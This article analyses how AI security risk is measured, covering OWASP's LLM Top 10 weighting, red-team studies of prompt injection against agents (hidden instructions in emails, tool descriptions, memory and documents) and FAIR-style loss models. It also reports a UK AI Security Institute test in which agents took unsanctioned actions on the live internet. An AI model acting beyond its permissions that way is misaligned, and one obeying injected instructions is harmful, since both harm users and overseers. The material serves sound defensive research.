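The incident records clearly explain only one of the four moves, Misinformation's rise of two places. It ranked near the bottom in the votes but near the top in the records. The category covers false or misleading output that seems credible enough to influence a person, a workflow or an agent. Unbounded Consumption rose four places because practitioners now worry more about the cost of running models. The junk mail that runs up the shop's bill belongs in this category, but has no category of its own in the agentic Top 10. Both the votes and the records supported Excessive Agency's rise. Improper Output Handling fell five places, although OWASP widened its scope. Advait Patel,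 a security engineer quoted by ReversingLabs, attributes the fall to other risks on the list being more urgent.

Larry Maccherone, a software executive also quoted by ReversingLabs, disputes the high rank of Excessive Agency. He argues that an agent needs freedom to find and repair its own security gaps, so restricting the agent makes it less secure. He is objecting to the usual remedy more than to the ranking, since too much freedom could still be the third most serious risk even if taking it away did some harm.

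OWASP changed the definitions as well as the order. Prompt Injection now includes instructions hidden in images and audio, and Data and Model Poisoning includes tampering with a model during fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts it to a task. Regrouping threats this way can change the ranks by itself. The identifiers change with the ranks, so a security report that cites one has to give the year. "LLM10" means Unbounded Consumption in the 2025 edition and Improper Output Handling in the 2026 one.

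### What did OWASP average?

The press reports give the two weights but no formula, and the most obvious formula doesn't fit the result. Suppose OWASP had averaged ranks. Voters put Prompt Injection first. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, it would not have made the top ten on raw incidents alone, so its rank in the records was eleventh at best. Its average would then be at least:

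0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5

Votes and records agree fully on Sensitive Information Disclosure, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). It would have taken first place from Prompt Injection if both had ranked it second, for an average of 2.0, or even if both had ranked it third.

OWASP may have averaged scores instead, in which case a large enough lead among voters could keep Prompt Injection first. It may also have adjusted the raw count before combining it with the vote. The choice matters to anyone who wants to reproduce the list or work out how close the top places were.

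### Why the vote counts for more

The project leads deliberately gave incident records a quarter of the weight. They describe the list as a consensus product and write that "one noisy year of data does not get to overturn the judgment" of practitioners. They consider that share enough to move a risk by one tier when votes and records differ sharply.

Practitioners know about attacks that are missing from public databases, such as those their employers never disclosed and those that nearly succeeded. They can also react to a new kind of product before anyone has filed a report about it.

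The most serious problem with the records is bias, because a count that misses the same kinds of event every year stays wrong however many records the project collects. Noise is a smaller problem: if a category has 10% of 6,639 independent records, chance alone would typically shift its share by less than half a percentage point. Conditions may change from one year to the next, which is a better reason than noise not to rely on a single year.

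Votes can be biased too. Prompt Injection has come first for three editions in a row, and practitioners who vote on the next edition have usually seen the last one, so their hundreds of votes are not independent. Security specialists may also pay more attention to attackers than to ordinary mistakes, which could explain why they rank Misinformation so low. If the vote mostly repeats what the profession already believes, giving it 75% of the weight limits how much the evidence best able to correct those beliefs can change the ranking.

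An invented example shows how much the weights can matter. A trade association asks shops to vote for the most serious of three threats to their refund agents. It also collects incident records, then combines the percentages from the votes and the records.

| Threat | Votes | Records | Score at 75/25 | Score at 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An email redirects a refund | 50% | 10% | 40 | 30 |
| An email makes the agent send out customer records | 32% | 30% | 31.5 | 31 |
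| The agent gives a customer false information | 18% | 60% | 28.5 | 39 |

When the vote counts for 75% of the score and the incident records for 25%, the redirected refund ranks first and the false information last. An even split reverses the order, and the false information takes first place once the vote's weight falls below about 61%. At 75%, a lead of one percentage point in the vote offsets a deficit of three in the records.

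If the association averaged ranks instead of percentages, the order at 75/25 would be the same, but all three threats would tie at 50/50. Averaging ranks ignores the size of each lead, including false information's large lead in the records.

OWASP's decision to give the vote 75% of the weight and the incident records 25% is a policy choice. Statistics has a standard rule for combining independent, unbiased measurements of the same quantity, which is to weight each by the inverse of its variance. That rule doesn't really apply here because, as Patel points out, the vote reflects what practitioners worry about, while the records reflect what has gone wrong. If it did apply, the weights would mean that the typical error in the records was about 1.7 times the typical error in the vote, and OWASP doesn't claim to have estimated either error. OWASP could make its choice easier to judge by publishing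 the order at several different weights.

### Does a low count mean a good defence?

OWASP attributes the low count for Prompt Injection to a "defense effect". Security teams work hard to stop it, so "fewer clean exploits reach a public database", and the count understates the danger. This is plausible, and a low count that results from good defenses is no reason to weaken them.

A threat could also have a low count because it is rare, or because the classifiers filed its incidents under their consequences rather than under the threat itself. OWASP could tell these explanations apart by counting blocked attempts, or by comparing companies with and without strong defences. Without such evidence, people could attribute a low count to strong defences for any risk that experts already fear.

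Wilson's own view of prompt injection complicates the explanation, because he told ReversingLabs that attackers improve their techniques faster than models learn to detect them. The two claims can both be true if limits around the model prevent harm after an attacker has fooled it, as a card check in the payment service would. But those limits are also the main remedy for Excessive Agency, and OWASP takes the records for that threat as evidence that damage is occurring.

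OWASP also resolves the two largest disagreements between its vote and the incident records by siding with the more alarming source. For Prompt Injection it trusts the vote over the lower figure in the records, and for Misinformation it treats the records as a warning that the vote is too low. This is a reasonable precaution for someone deciding what to defend against, but it works less well for a ranking, where one risk can only rise if another falls.

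If the shop's refund agent has no filter for injected instructions and its payment tool accepts any account, a low incident count among companies with better defences doesn't show that the agent is safe. The vote is probably a better guide to its risk of prompt injection.

### How events go missing from the record

An event has to pass several steps before it counts towards a category:

records = events × share noticed × share reported × share filed in that category

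In an invented example, attackers redirect 1,000 refunds in a year, and refund agents give 400 harmful false answers. Shops notice 20% of the redirected refunds and report 5% of those, which produces 10 records in an incident database. Customers notice 90% of the false answers, and 25% of those reach the database, which produces 90 records. Even if the people who keep the database make no errors, it has nine times as many records of false answers as of redirected refunds, although false answers were less than half as common.

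Some attacks leave almost no trace. A false refund rule in the agent's memory produces payments that look like ordinary refunds, and a shop that keeps poor logs may never connect them. A false answer to a customer is easier to notice because the customer has it in writing and may complain.

Whether an incident is reported depends on the law and on how embarrassing it is, as well as on the harm it does. A shop may have to tell its customers that their addresses leaked but can keep quiet about losing $500. New reporting rules can therefore change the counts even if the attacks don't change, and the rules don't cover all risks equally. A European reporting duty took effect on 11 September 2026, but *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as "aimed elsewhere", not at excessive agency.

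Vulnerability databases also leave out many weaknesses, because they mostly list flaws that have a public identifier, such as a CVE number. Researchers and vendors usually request one for a product that many people use. If a shop writes a careless instruction for its own agent, the resulting weakness is unlikely to get an identifier, because nobody else runs that agent. Excessive permissions are often this kind of weakness. The number of identifiers is also a poor measure of the number of attacks. A database could list 50 flaws that nobody ever exploits and one flaw in a popular plugin that leads to 500 thefts.

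Widely used products also produce more reports. Suppose one assistant has a million users and 200 recorded incidents, while another has a thousand users and 20 incidents. The second has a tenth as many incidents but 100 times as many per user. Counts by category have the same problem. Nearly every language model application can give a false answer, but only those with tools can misuse them. Misinformation may therefore rank first in a count of all applications even if excessive permissions cause more trouble among agents that can make payments. To correct for this, OWASP would need to know how many applications of each kind are in use.

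A plain count also gives each record equal weight. An hour wasted on a false answer counts as much as a company's loss of its customer database. So even a complete count would rank threats by frequency, and the shop's owner would still need an estimate of the loss from each.

### Is the agentic Top 10 a ranking?

OWASP (2025) announced the agentic Top 10 in December 2025 without describing a comparable method for ordering it. OWASP promises "data-driven guidance" but mentions no vote on the order, incident count or weights. It also doesn't state whether the numbers from ASI01 to ASI10 run from most to least serious.

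The three threats that the announcement highlights by name are the first three on the list: goal hijacking (which it calls "Agent Behavior Hijacking"), tool misuse and privilege abuse. This suggests that the compilers put the most prominent threats first, but prominence could mean frequency, severity or how easy a threat is to explain. The incidents that the project leads named for six of the ten categories don't explain the order either, because one example shows that a threat has occurred, not that it occurs more often than the next one on the list.

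Until OWASP publishes a reason for the order, it is safest to treat ASI01 to ASI10 as labels. A company that fixed tool misuse (ASI02) before memory poisoning (ASI06) only because of their numbers would be relying on a comparison that OWASP may never have made.

The December 2025 edition of OWASP's agentic list still appears to be the current one in early October 2026. OWASP's September announcement refers to the list as an existing resource and doesn't mention a new edition. Some contributors called it the "2026" edition when it came out, but it predates the LLM list of August 2026. OWASP has not yet announced a similar check of the agentic list against incident records.

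## Can attack tests supply the likelihood?

Incident records include only the attacks that somebody noticed and reported. Researchers who attack an agent in a test see every result, including the failures, so they can calculate an attack success rate, the share of test attacks that achieve their goal. This rate looks like the likelihood that a CVSS base score leaves out. It also distinguishes an attack that works three times in ten from one that works three times in a thousand, which CVSS can't do.

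To test the refund agent, researchers would first fix the scenario, including the standing instruction, the tools and the customer's order. They might then write 20 malicious emails and run each one five times, because a language model can respond differently to the same text. A person, a simple program or another language model would check each run for a payment to the attacker's account. If two of the 100 runs include such a payment, the success rate is 2%.

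The 2% is an average across all the emails, and one email may have worked in two of its five runs. An attacker who finds that email can expect to succeed far more often than 2% of the time. The average also depends on how effective the other emails are. Adding 100 emails that never worked would lower it from 2% to about 0.3% without making the agent any safer.

### Ten agents and 210 attacks

*Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, October 2025) reports a large test of this kind, which compared 34 language models by placing each one inside the same ten invented agents. Most of the team worked for Lakera, an AI security company.

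The researchers froze an agent at the moment when its model reads the attack, and scored only the model's next output. They call this moment a "threat snapshot". They could do this without building complete agents because a language model keeps no memory between calls. The surrounding software sends it everything it needs each time.

| Agent | Where the attack arrives | What the attacker wants |
|---|---|---|
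| Cycling coach | Chat | The agent's confidential instructions |
| Travel planner | A website | A phishing link in the itinerary |
| Desktop assistant | The description of a tool | The user's chat history |
| Mental health chatbot | Chat | Profanity |
| Personal assistant | An entry in long-term memory | Replies only about Winnie the Pooh |
| Investment adviser | A company document | A favourable recommendation |
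| Code reviewer | A file of coding rules | Malicious code in a proposed fix |
| Shopping assistant | Chat | A list of the agent's tools |
| Company messenger | Chat | An email to all staff in the chief executive's name |
| Legal assistant | A public court filing | Protected information about witnesses |

Each agent has three levels of defence. The first has only minimal security instructions. The second has more detailed instructions and, where relevant, more harmless material around the attack. The third uses the minimal instructions but adds a check by the same language model, acting as a judge.

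The attacks came from a game with 947 recruited players. The researchers randomly assigned each player to one of seven models and scored their attempts from 0 to 100. The players produced 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 scored above 75. The researchers replayed those on all seven models and kept the best seven for each agent and level, which left 210 attacks, about 0.1% of the total.

In the final test, each of the 10 agents faced its 21 attacks five times at each of the three levels, which gave 3,150 outputs for each model. A program scored every output from 0 to 1. The researchers averaged the five runs of each attack, then the attacks on each agent at each level, then the 30 combinations of agent and level. They call the result the model's vulnerability score, and lower is better.

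The vulnerability score counts partial successes, so it is not quite a success rate. For the legal assistant, the program averages two checks, one on the address of the outgoing email and one on its contents. A model that sent the right information to the wrong address would get about 0.5, although the attacker would receive nothing. An overall score of 0.5 could mean that half the attacks succeeded fully and the rest failed, or that every attack scored 0.5.

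### Which models resisted

The researchers tested some models both with and without reasoning (intermediate text that a model writes before it answers), so two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, took the first three places. With reasoning on, Grok 4 scored 0.20, GPT-5 scored 0.28 and Qwen3-32B scored 0.59. These models date from 2025, so the scores help little in choosing among the models on sale in October 2026, though the general patterns may last longer.

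Reasoning lowered the vulnerability score of most models, though two of the smallest became more vulnerable. Bazinska and colleagues note that this contradicts an earlier study based on a public competition. Larger models were not clearly safer than smaller ones from the same family. More capable models tended to be more secure, but the two most capable ranked only 8th and 14th for security. Models that companies offer only as a service did better than those anybody can download, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the services often include extra filters.

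The researchers also checked whether their own choices had determined the order. Most of it stayed the same when they used three times as many attacks, or only the best attack in each scenario. They then had a language model rewrite the attacks for ten new scenarios. The new order had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the original, where 1 would mean identical orders, and the researchers report that about 97% of random orders would have had a lower correlation.

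That percentage fits a ranking of seven models. With 34 models, practically no random order would reach a correlation of 0.75. The check therefore probably covered only seven models, perhaps the ones from the game, and supports the full ranking less than it seems to. When the researchers had the rewritten attacks adapted back to the original scenarios, the correlation was only 0.57. They conclude that attack quality affects the order more than the choice of scenarios does.

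### Following an attack through a whole agent

*A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on a complete agent, an NVIDIA research assistant that searches documents and the web, summarises what it finds, refines the summary and writes a final report. The team, from NVIDIA and Lakera, tested 22 scenarios with 21 attacks each, ran every attack five times, and measured the result at three stages. This produced 2,310 runs and 6,930 scores.

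Malicious requests from the agent's own user kept their effect, scoring 0.42 on average at the first stage and 0.44 in the final report. The average score for attacks hidden in material the agent retrieved fell from 0.38 to 0.17. A test that stopped after the first model call would have made the risk from hidden attacks look more than twice as high. The paper reports reductions of 68% and 65% at the two later stages, but the averages fit only if those percentages are the shares of the risk that remained, meaning that each stage removed about a third.

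An agent with a low average score could still be unsafe. At least one attack succeeded in 19 of the 22 scenarios. The team then gave the final stage instructions against irrelevant links and text, and tested them in a few scenarios where the agent had been consistently vulnerable. The average score fell by about half, but each of these scenarios still had at least one run with the maximum score.

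Most of these results relied on another language model, GPT-4.1, to score outcomes as 0 (failure), 0.5 (partial success) or 1 (success). Ghosh and colleagues compared its scores with human labels on 99 final reports and found an exact match in 76.8% of cases. The model scored higher than the humans in 9.1% of cases and lower in 14.1%. Its average score was 0.27, compared with 0.30 for the humans.

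The paper also reports 98% agreement if errors of 0.5 are allowed, but on a three-point scale, a judge that always answered 0.5 would score 100%. The human labels averaged 0.30, so between 40% and 70% of them must have been 0, and a judge that always answered 0 would have matched them exactly that often. GPT-4.1 matched them exactly 76.8% of the time, which is about 7 to 37 percentage points better than always answering 0.

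Judges' errors matter less for an average over thousands of runs than for a single run, if they roughly cancel out. They matter more when successful attacks are rare. If a judge wrongly reports success in 2% of failed attacks, attacks will appear to succeed 2% of the time against an agent that resists all of them.

The choice of judge can also change the rate. In a second experiment, on requests for harmful content, three judge models agreed with one another only 66% of the time. A general-purpose judge model classified 24% of the attacks as successful, and a small specialised one classified 21% as successful, apparently on the same task. The paper also defines its "overall attack success rate" as the share of attacks that the system detects or blocks, which is the opposite of the usual meaning. Readers should therefore check what the researchers counted before reusing a study's rate.

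### How a composite can mislead

Some researchers combine test results with other measures into a single score. Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, ranked five language models with a composite in December 2025:

composite = w₁ × prompt injection success rate + w₂ × backdoor success rate + w₃ × training risk

A backdoor is a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, for example by writing malicious code. Training risk is a score from 0 to 1 for the severity of attacks on a model's training. The three weights reflect expert opinion, and the researchers took the inputs from published studies instead of testing the models together.

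GPT-4o ranked as the most vulnerable model, with a composite score of 0.95. DeepSeek-R1 was highly vulnerable to prompt injection, but Foundjem and colleagues attribute its lower composite score to insufficient data on backdoors and training. A reader who chose a model by its composite score could therefore prefer DeepSeek-R1 because researchers had studied it less.

Suppose, for example, that the three weights are equal and a model has a prompt injection rate of 0.9 but no data for the other two measures. Its composite is 0.3 if the missing values count as zero, and 0.9 if the researchers average only the data they have. The true value could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.97, depending on the missing results. It would be better to publish that range, or to rank the models on prompt injection alone.

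Even with complete data, a composite score depends on what its designers chose to include. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) gives a weight of 0.4 to a vulnerability's potential impact and 0.2 each to its breadth, novelty and reproducibility. Scoring novelty is useful to a researcher looking for new attacks, but a shop is at more risk from a well-known attack, because criminals can copy it. Under these weights, a completely new attack that rarely works can outrank a familiar one that has the same impact and breadth and works every time.

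### Harm without an attacker

Success rates describe what happens when somebody attacks, but an agent can also take harmful steps that nobody asked for. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with agents using several models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It declared a security incident and contained it within about an hour of discovery. According to its technical paper, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), the attempts failed and caused no known harm.

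Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 15%, but this is not the rate for any one model. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute tested seven models and that both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from one run. That leaves nine runs for Mythos 5 and none for the other five models. If the runs had been split equally among the seven, Mythos 5 would have acted this way in about half of its runs. A different mix of models would have raised or lowered the pooled rate, even if each model's own rate had stayed the same.

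The test conditions also differed greatly from those of a normal product. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that neither model is commercially available in the tested configuration, and that the institute advised "caution and nuance" in interpreting the incident.

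In one respect, a rate like this is easier to turn into a frequency than an attack success rate, because the operator can multiply it by the known number of jobs the agent does instead of the unknown number of attacks. But the jobs have to be similar to the ones tested. A shop that applied the 8% to a refund agent handling 10,000 emails a year would expect about 800 harmful runs, which is implausibly many for an agent with no open internet access and no instruction to break into anything.

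### From one attempt to fifty

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a success rate of 2% and 50 attempts, this is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2% | 10% | 63% |
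| 1% | 10% | 39% | 99% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | 99.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 20% | 89% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

A defence that halves the success rate can therefore help a lot or hardly at all. Over 50 attempts, a cut from 2% to 1% lowers the chance of at least one successful attack from 64% to 39%, but a cut from 20% to 10% leaves it above 99%. The instructions that NVIDIA's team added to the research assistant may have had a similarly limited effect against a persistent attacker, since they halved the average but did not stop every attack.

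Real attempts are not independent, because they target the same model with the same instructions and often reuse the same text. Suppose one malicious email in 50 always fools the refund agent and the other 49 never do. The average success rate is 2%, but an attacker who picks an email at random and sends it 50 times has only a 2% chance of any success. If instead half the emails work 4% of the time and the rest never work, the average is still 2%, but 50 copies of a randomly chosen email have about a 44% chance of succeeding at least once.

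If the average rate is 2%, this kind of dependence makes 64% an overestimate. The expected number of successes is still one in all three cases. That number matters more for redirected refunds, where each success costs another $500. For the customer database, the chance of at least one success matters more, since the first leak does most of the damage.

Attackers who learn from their failures, by contrast, raise the chance of a successful attack. If an attacker's success rate is 2% for the first 25 emails and 10% for the next 25, the chance of at least one success is about 96%. The refund agent helps the attacker learn if it gives a reason each time it refuses. An attacker could also rent the same language model and practise in private, so the first email that reaches the shop may already be a strong one.

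The game shows how much the quality of attacks can matter. Bazinska and colleagues withheld the strongest attacks from the public dataset. The attacks they released score 0.18 on average, and the 210 best score 0.56. Part of this gap exists because the researchers chose the 210 for their high scores. Still, an operator who tested an agent only with the public attacks could seriously underestimate what a skilled attacker would achieve. Ghosh and colleagues make the same point about fixed sets of attacks in general, which can prove that an agent is weak but not that it is secure.

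### What is missing from a success rate

Even an accurate success rate is only one part of a likelihood:

successful attacks a year = attempts a year × share that reach the model × success rate × share that other safeguards let through

If every email reaches the model and the payment tool accepts any account, the shop owner's invented figure of 40 redirected refunds a year could come from 2,000 malicious emails with a 2% success rate or from 80 with a 50% success rate. The owner cannot find out which case is closer to the truth by testing the model.

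The number of attempts is the hardest part to find. Foundjem and colleagues tried to correct for the popularity of each model family by dividing its count of recorded attacks by a weight based on downloads and citations. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 stayed first, with 218 recorded attacks and an adjusted figure of 237. Variants of BERT, an older language model, rose from fifth place to second, with 37 recorded attacks and an adjusted figure of 195.

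Correcting for popularity is sensible, but the formula fails for rarely used models. The weights run from 0 to 1, and the formula adds 0.0001 to avoid division by zero, so a single recorded attack for the least popular family would become 10,000. The published table avoids this because its lowest weight is 0.19. Even a good correction would be little help in estimating how many attacks one shop should expect.

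How many attacks reach the model depends on the agent. Bazinska and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot estimate the chance that an agent retrieves a poisoned document. Ghosh and colleagues also skipped this step by inserting their attacks directly into the search results. The omission could matter a lot for a research assistant that chooses among thousands of documents, but it matters little for the refund agent, because anybody can email the shop and the agent reads everything.

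Safeguards outside the model are just as important. The card check in the payment service keeps the success rate for redirected refunds close to zero, no matter how easily an email fools the model. A test that scored only the model's tool call would not measure this effect.

An operator without test results can estimate an attack's success rate from attacks on other systems. *FRAME* (2025), a method for assessing attacks on machine learning systems, uses records of attacks on systems with similar characteristics, and can produce an estimate even when no record matches exactly. Such an estimate is better than a guess. But the success rate of hidden attacks on NVIDIA's research assistant more than halved between two stages of the same agent, so a rate from a different agent could easily be wrong by a larger factor.

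A success rate also doesn't measure how much harm an attack does, so the attack with the highest rate may just be the one with the most modest goal. In the test with ten agents, making a personal assistant talk only about Winnie the Pooh counts as much as making a legal assistant leak details of protected witnesses.

### Comparing models and defences

Testers can reply that many decisions don't need a likelihood. Bazinska and colleagues want to help developers choose a model for an agent, and Ghosh and colleagues want to track whether an agent becomes safer as its developers change it. If every model faces the same attacks in the same scenarios, the test can show which one resists them better, even if nobody knows how often attacks occur. A shop's choice of model won't usually change how many malicious emails the shop receives, so the number of attempts is the same for each option.

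This is a good argument, and the results partly support it. The most secure model stayed the same at all three levels of defence. But the models' ranking changed with the type of task, so the shop should look at the scenarios closest to its own. The refund agent's main problem is outside text that triggers a tool call, and only two of the ten agents, the desktop assistant and the legal assistant, test exactly that.

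The published confidence intervals also account for less uncertainty than a buyer might assume. The researchers calculated them by resampling the repeated runs while keeping the attacks and scenarios fixed. The intervals therefore show how much a score might change if somebody repeated the same test, but not how much it might change with different attacks.

Equal test conditions can also favour one option. A model trained to resist well-known attacks will do well on a fixed test, but its advantage may shrink once attackers change their methods. The same is true of a new defence tested with attacks that predate it. A fairer comparison would give attackers the same amount of time to work against each model or defence.

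Neither study measured whether the agents still did their jobs. A refund agent that refuses every request would get a perfect security score, so the owner should include ordinary refund requests in the test and count how many the agent handles correctly.

The owner would also need far more than 100 runs. A test needs about 2,300 independent runs per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 1% and 2% at the usual 5% significance level. Repeatedly running the same 20 emails would not be enough, because the results would show how the models respond to those emails but very little about how they would respond to a new one.

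## Can the risk be stated as a probability and a loss?

The refund agent's owner doesn't know how many malicious emails will arrive next year, but can estimate a range for that number, for the share that will succeed and for the cost of each success. Combining these ranges gives an estimate of the year's losses. Unlike an AIVSS score, this estimate is in dollars, so the owner can compare it with the price of a repair or an insurance policy.

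### How FAIR breaks down a loss

An established method of this kind is Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR). *MAGIC* (2022), which proposes a way to assess how often cyber incidents occur, sets out its main terms. Threat event frequency is how often attackers try in a given period. FAIR calls the probability that an attempt succeeds "vulnerability", an unfortunate choice because the word usually means a weakness in a system. Some users call it susceptibility, which is clearer. The formula is:

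yearly loss = threat event frequency × susceptibility × loss per event

Multiplying the first two terms gives the loss event frequency. The loss per event includes the direct loss and side effects such as fines.

Suppose a large retailer runs the refund agent and counts each attacker's whole series of emails as one campaign. If 60 campaigns a year target the agent and 2% succeed, the loss event frequency is 1.2 a year. If each successful campaign obtains 40 refunds of $500, the loss per event is $20,000. The factors have to use the same unit, here the campaign. A success rate measured per email in an attack test would be too low, because a campaign contains many emails.

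*An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* (2025) extends FAIR to AI by giving two reasons an attack might succeed: weak access controls, or an AI system that isn't robust enough. The refund agent has both problems, because its payment tool accepts any account and its model can mistake an email for an instruction.

Analysts enter each factor as a range. One of that paper's examples has a minimum of 1 threat event, a most likely value of 5 and a maximum of 10. The PERT distribution, a common choice for such ranges, gives a mean of (1 + 4 × 5 + 10) ÷ 6, or about 5.2 events.

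A computer then simulates a year by drawing a frequency from its range, a number of events that fits that frequency, and a cost for each event. It repeats this many thousands of times and sorts the yearly totals. This is called Monte Carlo simulation. Multiplying the low ends of the ranges instead would give an unrealistically low estimate, because three independent factors all fall at or below their 5th percentiles in only one case in 8,000.

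The output is a distribution that shows the owner the chance of losing more than any given amount. *Risk Models as Mediating Artifacts* (2026) considers this an advance over CVSS but criticises FAIR for counting only financial losses. If the refund agent leaks customers' addresses, FAIR counts the fines and compensation the shop pays, but not the distress of customers who never complain.

### Two threats, two orders

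Suppose the retailer compares fraudulent refunds with a compromised software component, such as a library the agent depends on. All the figures are invented, and the calculations assume that events of each type occur independently at a steady rate and always cost the same.

| | Fraudulent refunds | Compromised component |
|---|---|---|
| Events a year | 1.2 | 0.02 (once in 50 years) |
| Loss per event | $20,000 | $2,000,000 |
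| Mean yearly loss | $24,000 | $40,000 |
| Years without a loss | 30% | 98% |
| Median year | $20,000 | $0 |
| 95th percentile | $60,000 | $0 |
| 99th percentile | $80,000 | $2,000,000 |

The compromised component ranks first by mean yearly loss, but fraudulent refunds rank first in the median year, which is the middle year when the simulated years are sorted by loss.

The mean is the better guide to how much prevention is worth over many years or many shops. Halving the frequency of component compromises would save $20,000 a year on average, while halving the fraud would save $12,000. The retailer should still compare each saving with the cost of the repair.

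The median is useful for planning an ordinary year, such as setting aside money for disputed refunds. But it is zero for any threat that occurs less than about once every 17 months, however large the loss would be. A retailer that ignored every threat with a median loss of zero would therefore overlook the one most likely to ruin it.

The retailer needs a high percentile to find out whether it could survive a bad year. Fraud still ranks first at the 95th percentile, but the component ranks first at the 99th. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) warns that Monte Carlo simulations tend to de-emphasise rare, severe risks. This simulation includes the rare event, but reporting only the median or the 95th percentile leaves it out.

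The ranking by mean loss also depends on how often the component is compromised, which nobody knows well. If that happens less often than once in 83 years, fraud has the higher mean loss. A retailer whose estimate ranges from once in 20 years to once in 200 can't tell which threat ranks first, but it knows that this frequency is the estimate to improve.

### FAIR for agents

Lebo's *A FAIR Artificial Intelligence (AI) Cyber Risk Playbook* adapted the method to generative AI in five steps. The FAIR Institute, which promotes FAIR, has since applied this version, called FAIR-AIR, to agents. The institute's *Manus AI Isn't the Risk, How You Use It Is* analyzes the example of an agent that changes a company's firewall rules on its own, starting with what the company wants the agent to do.

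FAIR Institute's *Risk-Based Approach to Leveraging Agents* puts an agent's susceptibility to targeted prompt injection close to 1.0 if the agent processes untrusted input, has access to sensitive systems or data, can change things or send messages outside the company, and has no human approval or other reliable check. The refund agent meets all four conditions.

A susceptibility of 1.0 is plausible for a persistent attacker but too high for a single email. Even the 210 strongest attacks that Bazinska and colleagues selected had an average score of 0.56. An analyst who applied 1.0 to each of 2,000 malicious emails would predict 2,000 thefts.

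The inputs are hard to find for ordinary software too. *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (2026) reports that analysts often lack good data for the scenario they are assessing, and struggle to estimate how susceptible a system is and how often attackers come into contact with it. Kovrr's *Quantify AI Risk to Support Confident, Data-Driven Decisions* adds that AI has little loss history and that companies' AI tools change from month to month, so estimates quickly go out of date. Kovrr sells a competing method, but its point about loss history is hard to dispute.

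### A model of attacks made with AI

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built much more detailed models, but of attacks that people make with AI, not attacks on agents. Their figures therefore can't be used for the refund agent, though the method could be. The team, led by the research group SaferAI, modelled nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. In each one:

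yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × harm per success

In one scenario, a gang of about ten experienced criminals breaks into a small company through a flaw in a web application, copies its data, encrypts its systems and demands a ransom. The team divided the attack into tactics from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue and kept the eleven whose failure would stop the attack. Two of them, both preparatory, succeed practically every time. The chance that the other nine all succeed is 6.4%, the same as if each succeeded about 74% of the time.

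Without AI, the team estimates that there are 10 such gangs, that each makes 200 attempts a year, and that a success costs the victim about $0.8 million:

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

Small errors compound in a long chain of steps. If all nine probabilities were a tenth higher, the chance of success would rise from 6.4% to about 15%, and the yearly harm would more than double.

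To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers used two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts how likely each step would be to succeed if the attackers had an AI that could solve every task up to a given point in the ranking. The experts also estimated how such an AI would change the number of attackers, their attempts and the damage.

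Nine of the 43 experts the team approached took part. For each value they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. They then discussed their answers and estimated again. For some questions, the benchmark was only weakly related to the value being estimated. The team used Cybench to estimate how AI would affect ransom negotiations, because its cryptography tasks give some indication of the quality of the encryption, but acknowledged that neither of its two benchmarks suited this step well.

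According to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's summary of the work, the human estimates for this one scenario cost $10,000 and took eight weeks. For the other eight scenarios, the team prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different experts. On the scenario estimated both ways, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The humans also expected a much larger increase in total harm than the model did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

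The models suggest that the AI of late 2025 raised expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. It fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies. Part of that fall may be an artefact of the language model's estimates, which often had narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. This removed some of the very costly outcomes and so lowered the mean.

In the language model's estimates, the 5th to 95th percentile range for yearly harm from ransomware against small companies is $8.8 million to $1.7 billion with late-2025 AI, and $30 million to $2.9 billion with an AI that solves every benchmark task. The two ranges largely overlap. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

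*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses a similar multiplication to estimate whether a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would cause more than $1 billion in harm, a benchmark taken from legislation. It estimates the additional attacks as a fraction of existing attacks. The paper acknowledges that this estimate may be too low, because the number of attacks may come to depend on how capable AI is rather than on the number of attackers.

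### Would one question do as well?

In the comments on SaferAI's summary, a reader named Fabien argued that experts would give better estimates if the team described the AI system to them and asked directly for the yearly damage. An expert can then account for attackers who make many more attempts once an attack proves profitable, and for defenders who spend more as losses grow. SaferAI's model treats its factors as independent and holds defences constant, so it leaves out both effects.

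The team replied that experts find narrow questions easier and interpret broad ones in different ways, so apparent disagreement about the damage may be disagreement about the scenario. It cited older research in which breaking a question down improved estimates. Unlike a single total, separate factors also show where the risk comes from.

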